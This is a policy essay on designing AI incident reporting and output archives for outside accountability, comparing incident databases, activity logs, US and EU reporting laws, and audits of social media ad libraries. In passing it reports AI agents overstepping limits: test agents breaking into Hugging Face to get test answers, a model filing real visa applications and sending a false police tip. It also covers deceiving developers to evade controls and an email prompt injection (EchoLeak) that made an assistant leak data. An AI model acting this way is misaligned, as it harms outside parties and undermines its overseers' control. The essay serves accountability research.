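# Designing AI incident and output archives for outside accountability

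## What these archives are and who needs them

AI incident archives record how AI systems have failed, and output archives record what they have produced. They serve accountability when outsiders such as researchers, journalists, courts and regulators can use them to check what an AI company says about its products. At present, the companies hold nearly all the records needed for such checks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that hundreds of millions of people use AI models, yet the data on what they do with them belongs to the firms that own the models. Two of those firms had recently published reports on how people use their chatbots, and neither report mentioned erotic or pornographic content.

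An incident archive collects reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or could have. The AI Incident Database, whose editors group press reports into one record per event, is a public example. An output archive stores all or a sample of what an AI system produced, with its context. An activity log automatically records a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning text (the working notes that many models write before they answer) and tool use. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) add metadata to this list, such as timestamps, location and anonymised user identifiers. They also want a separate log for each component of a system, such as a filter that screens answers before the user sees them.

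### One bad answer in three records

In a hypothetical case, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot searches the web, finds a pharmacy's page about paracetamol, applies the advice to ibuprofen and answers that the combination is safe. The combination actually raises the risk of serious bleeding. Four days later the man is in hospital, and his daughter tells a local newspaper.

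An incident archive would hold the newspaper's account, including the product, the rough date, the injury and perhaps a comment from the company, but it might not hold the exact words of the answer. An output archive would hold those words, along with the question, the time and the model version. It would also hold thousands of other answers about medicines, and nothing in it would mark this one as the answer that put somebody in hospital. The activity log would hold the company's standing instructions to the model, the search query, the text of the pharmacy page, the reasoning text in which the mix-up occurred, and the result of any safety filter.

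The newspaper's account and the log need a shared identifier before anyone can match them and get the whole story. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can include a conversation ID when they report a problem, which staff can then use to find the matching log. This lets the company, but not the newspaper, match the account to the log.

Suppose instead that a pharmacist had stopped the man in time. That would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and whether it enters an archive depends on the definition the archive follows. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The editors of the AI Incident Database accept "near harm" events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an incident by harm that occurred and uses a separate term, hazard, for events that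 could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" by actual harm and leaves near misses out. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An archive can therefore be complete by its own rules and still leave out a near miss that another archive records.

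How to count incidents is also unsettled. If the same wrong answer went to 400 people on warfarin, is that one incident or 400? Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incident records with company disclosures, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and files later lawsuits and fines under it. In doubtful cases it keeps records separate, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while failing to merge them only leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for cataloguing, but it means that an archive's incident total partly reflects the cataloguer's choices.

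### The questions outsiders bring

Usually, a court wants to know about one person's case, while a regulator wants to know about a pattern and whether it has stopped. Outsiders have five questions in all, and answering them all takes more than one kind of record.

1. Did this happen? The stored exchange settles it, whether it sits in an output archive or an activity log. An incident report is weaker evidence, because it often rests on a press story or a screenshot that the company can dispute.
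2. How often does it happen? This takes an output archive and a denominator, the total number of uses against which to set the failures.
3. To whom does it happen? The metadata in activity logs can show the country, and whether the same person came back. Incident reports describe only the people whose cases became known.
4. Why did it happen? Only the activity log, read with the system's technical documentation, comes close to an answer.
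5. Was it fixed? This takes outputs from before and after the fix, and a record of what changed between versions. An incident archive may hold the company's announcement of a fix, but that announcement is the very claim under test.

In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nobody outside the companies knew how many people had used chatbots to diagnose themselves or how often they got wrong answers. Incident archives cannot fill that gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound can show that a problem exists, but not that a product is getting safer, since reports may fall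 merely because journalists have lost interest.

Estimating how often an AI system fails does not require reading all of its outputs. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a small sample is enough, and the arithmetic supports this for common failures. If one medical answer in a thousand contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 10,000 answers will contain about ten such errors, and rarely fewer than four or more than seventeen. This is true whether the company serves a million medical answers a month or a billion. But a sample of that size is too small for rare disasters, since a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten million has only about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in it. Reports from the people affected, or the company's own alarms, remain the practical way to find such faults.

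The sample must also be random, but outsiders have so far had to rely on conversations that users volunteered. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat, a public set of conversations, by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that users of five chatbot services made public through shared links. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of psychologically harmful conversations, relied on cases that users reported themselves, through channels with limited reach. These collections are output archives of a kind. They can prove that a failure occurs, but not how often it occurs among ordinary users, because people who share or donate a conversation differ from people who do not. The delusion study calls on companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with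 independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

Ezell and colleagues examine the cause of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant hand over confidential data. Outsiders cannot tell from public information whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These faults may need different fixes. The activity log would help distinguish them, though imperfectly, since a model's reasoning text does not always match the process that produced its answer. Public collections rarely hold anything so detailed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared existing repositories and found that several, including the OECD's monitor, do not require a record of the mechanism behind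 a failure by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser).

### What social media companies built, and how it failed

Social media companies have faced similar demands for longer, and those demands led to three kinds of tool. An ad repository, or ad library, is a public, searchable store of the advertisements a platform has shown. A research API lets a researcher's software request data from the platform. A transparency report is a company's regular publication of totals, such as how many posts it removed and under which rule. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of report to Google in 2010. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published one, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply.

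Four failures recur in these tools. Entries are missing, so coverage, the share of eligible records that an archive actually contains, is lower than users suppose. Records disappear after publication, which makes it impossible to compare a company's conduct before and after a promise. Search tools are poor, so users may not find a record unless they already know its exact wording. Access is restricted, often by the company whose conduct is in question. Missing entries are the most misleading of these failures for anyone computing a rate, because users can't distinguish a gap in the archive from good behaviour.

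The EU has since made such tools compulsory for the largest services through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the Council of the EU text, Article 39 requires those that show ads to publish a searchable repository listing each ad's content, sponsor, dates, main targeting criteria and number of people reached, so that anyone can see who advertised what, and to whom. Article 40 opens data to regulators checking compliance and to researchers studying risks to society. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), vetted researchers, approved by a national authority, can apply for non-public data, while a wider group may use whatever the service displays publicly.

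The AI Act, a product-safety law in spirit, sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The duties grow with the risk of the use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act will require high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, to be capable of automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

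### How far the comparison holds

Designers of AI archives have good reason to learn from social media platforms. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared generative AI and social media on 21 features and found them alike on 12. Both record what users do, adapt to the individual, control which content appears, and conceal how they decide. Appel concludes that, for regulation, the remaining differences are mostly of degree. Companies in the two industries also have matching incentives. They choose what to count when they publish figures about their own failures, and Bommasani and colleagues found that social media companies seldom gave outsiders enough access to validate those figures.

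An archive of chatbot answers, though, is harder for outsiders to check than an ad repository. Many people see an advertisement, and the simplest test of a repository is for one of them to look for the ad there and see whether it is missing. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so no outsider can collect such answers independently and compare them with the company's archive. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay made the same point about research in general: chatbot conversations, unlike much of social media, are not open to view.

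Protecting privacy is also harder with conversations than with ads. Article 39 forbids including personal data about the people who saw an ad, and a platform can leave that data out without changing the ad itself. In a conversation, the personal details are often the content. If the warfarin, the dose and the sore back were removed from the invented case, a reader could no longer find the error.

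An ad repository also needs only one entry for each ad, with a count of how many people saw it. A chatbot composes each answer afresh, so the same question may get a correct answer once and a dangerous one the next time. The result is billions of separate records, and someone must decide which answers show the same failure before anyone can count how often it happened. Agent records are also much longer than ads. The record of a single long task can run to millions of words of web pages, commands and reasoning text, and a search box built for short ads would be of little help with it.

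Appel also points out that platforms mostly moderate after publication, while AI companies mostly shape what a model will produce before anybody sees it. Users notice when a platform removes their posts, but an archive of outputs would give no sign that a rule lay behind a softened or evasive answer unless it also kept the instructions and filter results.

Investigators have a better chance of reproducing a failure with AI than they ever had with the platforms. An investigator who has the same model version, settings and inputs can try to do so, as Ezell and colleagues propose for severe incidents, but this depends on the company keeping old versions in working order.

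The lessons about control therefore apply well to AI archives. Somebody other than the company should specify what the company counts, access should not depend on the company's goodwill, and voluntary disclosure may not last. But a complete public archive like the ad repository would be a poor fit, because it would expose everyone's conversations and hardly anyone could search it. Random samples under controlled access, with full logs available to investigators of particular incidents, would work better. This recommendation is an inference from the comparison, and the two DSA articles do not prescribe it.

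The EU has nonetheless begun to apply the platform rules to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, with the extra duties to follow by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will then have to publish a repository of the ads it shows in ChatGPT, and researchers will be able to invoke Article 40. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the case for designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the status of ordinary chats remains open. Even if ordinary chats are covered, the broader group of researchers gains little, because their right extends only to what a service displays in its public interface, as Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of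 “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) explains. Vetted researchers could ask for private conversations, but neither article obliges OpenAI to keep an output archive, and a company that does not have the data may ask the authority to amend the request.

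## How AI incidents get reported and which are missed

An AI failure can reach an incident archive in two main ways. Volunteers may find press coverage and write an entry in a public database, or the company may report the failure to an authority because a law requires it. Archives receive different events by each route. If the daughter in the warfarin case talks to a newspaper, the story could be in a database within weeks. But no US state law on AI incidents would require the company to report it, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one man's bleeding falls far short of the laws' definition of catastrophe.

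### From a news story to a database entry

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that American aviation companies must report incidents and accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but AI companies had no such duty. The database therefore collected events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Its founders call these "public incidents" and warn that they do not represent everything known to have gone wrong in the industry.

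A research assistant, Sam Yoon, gathered the first entries. Yoon took keywords from links that two earlier collectors had put together, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. Entries had to be relevant events with good enough information. Hypothetical and academic cases were excluded, as were cases without real harm, although the editors now accept near harms. The public can now submit alleged incidents, which the editors filter before publishing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the same procedure at two similar collections, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database. The OECD's monitor instead uses software that crawls the web for media reports and classifies them.

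This method of collection makes the sample uneven. Keywords from known incidents tend to find more incidents of the same kind, and the early search results still dominated the database when its editors described the method. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her can't tell a journalist about it, so there is no news story for a search to find. The sample also depends heavily on who has time to submit reports, and most of the top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim. A company with twice as many entries as another may have worse products, or it may have more users and more reporters watching it.

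The cause of an incident is harder to establish than the event itself. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two schemes for classifying them. They concluded that editors cannot avoid uncertainty about an incident's cause, the extent and severity of the harm, or the technical details of the system, and they proposed ways to work despite it. In the warfarin case, an editor with only the newspaper's account would do better to mark the cause "unknown" than to name one.

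A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that had also been reported elsewhere. No such figure can be calculated for the AI Incident Database because there is no fuller list of incidents to compare it with.

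Its founder, Sean McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would supply the missing cases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he admits that this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames liability. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain a written record of harm. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". Those records stay inside the company unless a law or a court requires their disclosure.

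### From a company to an authority

No general US federal law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Older rules cover some incidents. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may not have to report it.

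Three states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists those three:

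- death or bodily injury after somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model.

The remaining category is the one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

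The table compares these state duties with the EU's and with the US federal process that began in October 2026. The California entries follow the text of the statute on CounselStack, a legal research site, and the New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | No access to reports; anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
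| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | A new state office, DIGIT; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | No access to reports; anonymised totals each year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | No routine sharing of lessons, even among developers |
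| US federal process | Control incident or near miss | "Immediately", with no general legal duty behind it | NIST, the NSA and CISA, with a further process in design | Whatever the company chooses to share |

Both state statutes require a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company can meet this requirement in a paragraph, without attaching logs. In both states, members of the public can also report incidents. California takes their reports confidentially through the same portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

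A reporting deadline also does little to prevent delay if the company detects the incident late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if the tip had been reportable, California's 15-day period would have begun only in September. New York's period can start a little earlier, when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but neither law limits how long a developer can take to detect one.

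The serious incidents that must be reported under Article 55 of the AI Act include injury, infringements of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. A hospital stay caused by a chatbot's answer might therefore count, if the provider found out about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, covers how to report these incidents. The reports go to the AI Office and in effect form a private archive.

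The federal process took shape within days. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way for companies to flag incidents. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA defends government and infrastructure networks.

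That guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator, even if nobody outside is affected. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions do not count, because the agent was following somebody's direction. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The ten recommended practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

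This trigger is the widest in the table, but it carries the weakest obligation. It appears to cover an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that could not load a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The harm-based state categories would not apply, since nobody was hurt and the department said its systems had not been compromised, but Anthropic still reported the episode.

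Federal guidance could also change the state systems. Both states may let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's text does not require this. A federal standard could therefore leave California's archive empty even if every company complied with the law. There are also doubts about the federal recipient. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the NIST centre that helped write the guidance were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

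### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intruders were agents it had been testing. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

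Arnold and Llerena show how such a serious event could fall outside the definition. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the three categories based on harm. The deception category has three conditions, all of which an incident must meet. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions to obtain the answers to a test, but public accounts did not establish whether they had tried to hide this. The second condition excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and is arguably met because this test was designed to measure hacking skill. The incident must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a break-in with limited losses is far from mass casualties.

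California needs to know a good deal about an incident before its law requires anyone to report it. To tell whether agents concealed their actions, for instance, the state would need the activity logs, which the developer holds. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to provide this kind of information, so a law should not demand it as a condition of reporting. Their argument is persuasive for a duty as light as California's. If a company must send only a date and a short description, requiring too many reports does little harm compared with missing an important one.

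OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the break-in, but the EU's reporting threshold is also disputed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, are less sure the break-in was reportable, since it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Fischer and Presta also report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began an investigation.

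California had to use other powers. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the break-in (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). But a subpoena helps only when the authorities already know that something happened. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and OpenAI had kept quiet, California's officials would have received no report and had no reason to ask for one.

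OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but a threshold modelled on one incident may not suit future ones. It would probably miss the visa applications, which involved no break-in, and the false police tip.

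### What reformers would add

The broadest set of remedies comes from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance research organisation published in September 2026. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
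4. Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions reliably.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which would limit the legal risk of reporting early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near-miss reporting would improve an archive's coverage the most, because whether a fault gets reported would depend less on luck. The same fault may let a rogue agent harm someone or no one, depending on which website the agent happens to reach. But AI agents run into their limits constantly, and a duty to report every blocked attempt would overwhelm an authority with trivial cases. The federal guidance excludes some of these by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and by asking companies to set their own severity scores. Those scores would need checking,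 because a company could use them to decide which incidents it reports.

Attribution matters because, without it, one event can be recorded as two. A victim can see that an agent has attacked its systems without knowing whose agent it was, and Hugging Face's announcement came five days before OpenAI's. Until someone connects the two accounts, one archive may list an attack by an unknown party and another a test that went wrong.

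The fix-and-follow-up recommendation would help establish whether a company has repaired a fault. According to the brief, even the EU does not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

McGregor's advice to governments is more cautious. He would start with AI security incidents, because governments already know how to collect security data and companies resist this less than a register of harms. A security register would have captured the Hugging Face break-in, but it would leave out the case of the man on warfarin and psychological harm from chatbots until governments widened its scope. This is a practical first step, but the register should be labeled as limited to security, as McGregor recommends, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of AI harm in general.

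All these proposals concentrate on the companies that build the largest models. The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argues that this is too narrow. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that training compute is a poor guide to an agent's risk. They would look at how independently the agent acts, where it is deployed, and what tools it can use. A small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions.

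Requiring developers to report incidents produces no reports about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers never see what the copies do. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models, as well as common standards and cheaper ways to report.

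Their case is strong where the deployer is a hospital or a bank, which has staff, records and an existing regulator. It is weaker for a hobbyist running an agent at home, and weaker still for a criminal, who will not report incidents. For those cases an archive must rely on victims and security researchers. Other industries also collect reports from a mix of sources. Wei and Heim describe how reports of pesticide harm reach US authorities through farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, among others. SB 53 encourages reports about less capable models but does not require them. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day need more legislation.

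### Should reports be confidential?

Supporters of confidentiality argue that candid incident reports create legal risk. Such a report sets out what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguard was missing, and Hoefer notes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent failures. The risk is real, and McGregor recalls that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand further suits waiting on the outcome. He wants the AI industry to learn from aviation's blameless culture, in which people report failures because they trust that the system exists to prevent the next one.

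The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and other staff. Wei and Heim explain that such programmes rarely also serve as tools of accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a regulator that may fine them. They suggest that separate systems for learning and for accountability may work better than one system for both.

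Aviation is an imperfect precedent for keeping AI incident reports secret. Its voluntary programmes supplement compulsory reporting, and they protect individual employees who speak up. The state AI laws keep companies' reports confidential, though companies have their own lawyers and their own reasons to write as little as possible. Crashes are also hard to hide, so outsiders can compare at least the worst events with the official record. A model's misbehaviour in a company's test environment may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

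California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist cannot find out whether a company reported an incident, whether its account matched what it told the public, or whether the state office did anything about it. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, but the act does not give private citizens the right to sue, according to Bot Mutiny.

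The exemptions also encourage less candour than their supporters might hope. Neither state's reporting section promises immunity, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, so a careful company lawyer would still keep the description short. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a better arrangement, in which companies gain some protection from liability for what they report but face legal sanctions if they misreport negligently or deliberately. This protection should cover the act of reporting but not the victim's claim for the harm itself, because otherwise a company could avoid paying for an injury by reporting it.

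Confidential reporting also loses the benefits of public discussion. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face break-in, academics, rival companies' employees and sceptics online raised many of the questions that investigators needed to ask, such as how hard the test environment was to escape. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities privately, though it is unclear how they use the agreement. Such an arrangement may make products safer, but it gives outsiders no information they can check.

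### Would de-identified summaries be enough?

California and New York have chosen a compromise in which the state keeps the incident reports and publishes aggregated information from them. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

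Aggregate totals could show whether reports are becoming more common or whether one kind of failure dominates, but outsiders could not use them to check a particular company's claims. If a summary recorded four incidents and a company had publicly admitted to one, nobody outside could tell whether that one was among the four, or whether the others involved the same company.

Aggregated totals also prevent outsiders from estimating how many incidents both routes have missed, because the estimate requires matching individual incidents between them. Suppose a press database lists 60 incidents in a year, an official list has 40, and 20 appear on both. The press has then found half of the official incidents. If it finds other incidents at the same rate, its 60 are half of the total, which is about 120. The two lists together contain 80, so about 40 incidents are on neither. This estimate would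 probably be too low, because dramatic events tend to reach both lists, but it would be far better than having none.

Publishing a separate summary of each incident, without the company's name, would solve the matching problem, but readers could still work out which company was involved. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a summary describing agents that escaped a test and attacked a platform for sharing models would identify OpenAI to anybody who had read the news. Removing the kind of target, the month and the type of model might protect the company, but it would make the summary too vague to match with anything. De-identification works best for near misses that nobody outside the company has heard of. Confidentiality is also easiest to justify as a way to encourage reports in those cases, since no victim is waiting for an explanation.

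It would be better to divide incidents by who was affected. Incidents that harmed or intruded on somebody outside the company should get a public entry naming the company, with a short delay if a security hole is still open. Near misses could stay confidential, with a de-identified summary of each. Both kinds of entry need an identifier that press databases can also use. Existing law covers only part of this. California and the EU already require reports of some serious incidents, and New York will from January. GovAI proposes compulsory near-miss reporting and independent investigations, while Matias and Zhang propose duties along the supply chain. The split between named and de-identified entries and the shared identifier are inferences from the weaknesses of the present systems.

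## Which AI outputs are recorded and how to measure the gaps

Incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. An output archive can also contain unnoticed failures, depending on which outputs it records. Ad repositories have used several rules for deciding what to include, and researchers who audited the repositories worked out how to estimate what was missing.

### How a label decides what an archive contains

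In 2020 Facebook's Ad Library showed every ad that was running. Once an ad stopped, it stayed in the library only if it had the label for ads about "social issues, elections or politics". Advertisers had to declare such ads, and Facebook looked for undeclared ones, mostly with software.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, explain what happened to a political ad that the advertiser hadn't declared as political. If Facebook caught the ad before it ran, it never entered Facebook's ad library. If Facebook caught it later, the company took it down but kept a copy in the library, with a note that it had run without a disclaimer. If Facebook never caught it, it disappeared from the library when the campaign ended. The library therefore held almost none of the political ads that Facebook had missed.

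Le Pochat and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting ads while they were still visible. From July 2020 to February 2021, their software visited the pages of advertisers that had run at least one labelled ad, about once a day. It checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had added the label. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. To avoid arguments about what counts as political, they measured missed ads only among parties, candidates and similar advertisers, which Facebook's rules required to declare every ad.

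Those advertisers left 122,973 ads undeclared. Facebook detected 6,010 of them, or 4.9%, and missed 116,963. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 American ads that Facebook itself had labelled political, and judged that 55% were not.

Among pages that described themselves as political, Facebook missed 0.85% of ads in the United States, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. These figures are no longer current, but an AI company's safety filter could easily have the same weakness. If it worked well in English and badly in Macedonian, an archive of flagged answers would contain few Macedonian failures, and the product would seem safer for Macedonian speakers than for English speakers.

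The audit relied on Facebook's library to list every running ad. The researchers had no reason to doubt that the list was complete, but they couldn't confirm it. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) describes a method that doesn't depend on the company's list. Browser extensions collected the ads that Brazilian users saw, and of 38,110 ads without the political label, software classified 835, or about 2%, as political. This method covers only the people who install the extension.

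The DSA removed part of the problem by requiring the largest platforms to archive all ads, whatever their subject. But influencers' paid posts are archived only if the creator labels them. A European Commission check, cited in Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), found that 97% of influencers published commercial posts but only 20% consistently disclosed them. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, calls the archives of such posts on Meta, TikTok and Snapchat practically unusable, mainly because creators don't label their content.

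### What happened when platforms banned the label

Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in September and October 2025, shortly before new EU transparency rules took effect. Meta was then supposed to remove any ad it recognised as political. Political ads it missed ran as ordinary ads, without the spending figures that political ads used to carry. Hungary's election in April 2026 was an early test of this arrangement.

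Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025), a civil liberties group's summary of Hungarian reporting, describes how Google moved between 60% and 70% of the major parties' ads from the previous year into non-political categories, including "Home & Garden". On Facebook, a pro-government group paid to promote three AI-generated videos, which reached more than 3.5 million users. Outsiders could not find out how much the group had spent because Meta had not classed the videos as political.

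Labels could also arrive too late to be informative. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) followed four Facebook pages with unidentified operators, which ran 662 ads aimed at a single constituency. The researchers repeatedly saw Meta add the political label between checks, in some cases after the ad had stopped running. The library shows only an ad's current label, so a later visitor could not tell that the ad had run without one.

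The ban had some effect. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), from a European network of disinformation researchers, concludes that online political advertising clearly fell from earlier elections, although the governing party and its allies repeatedly broke Meta's ban. The size of the fall is much harder to establish. Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025* reports that neither company published usable spending data after September 2025, so the institute had to stop monitoring six months before the vote.

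The evidence on YouTube is especially thin. In *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), Liberties found no detailed public evidence of systematic evasion there, but warned that this may be because outsiders could see so little. When an ad breaks Google's ban, Google removes it from the public repository, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the ad contained. Liberties wants the EU's planned repository of political ads to include those that a platform later removes, rejects or reclassifies.

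An AI archive needs a similar rule for answers that a filter blocks or rewrites. Without the blocked answers, outsiders can't tell whether a filter is stopping dangerous advice or refusing harmless questions.

### Looking for ads that people have seen

The most direct way to test an archive is to collect items elsewhere and then search the archive for them. The nonprofit Mozilla and the research firm CheckFirst did this for the ad repositories of 11 companies between December 2023 and January 2024. They captured 100 ads at random on each platform and searched the repositories for them 24 hours later by keyword or advertiser.

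| Platform | Share of ads found | Range consistent with a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 55–74% |
| Google Search | 67% | 57–76% |
| Bing | about 75% | 65–83% |
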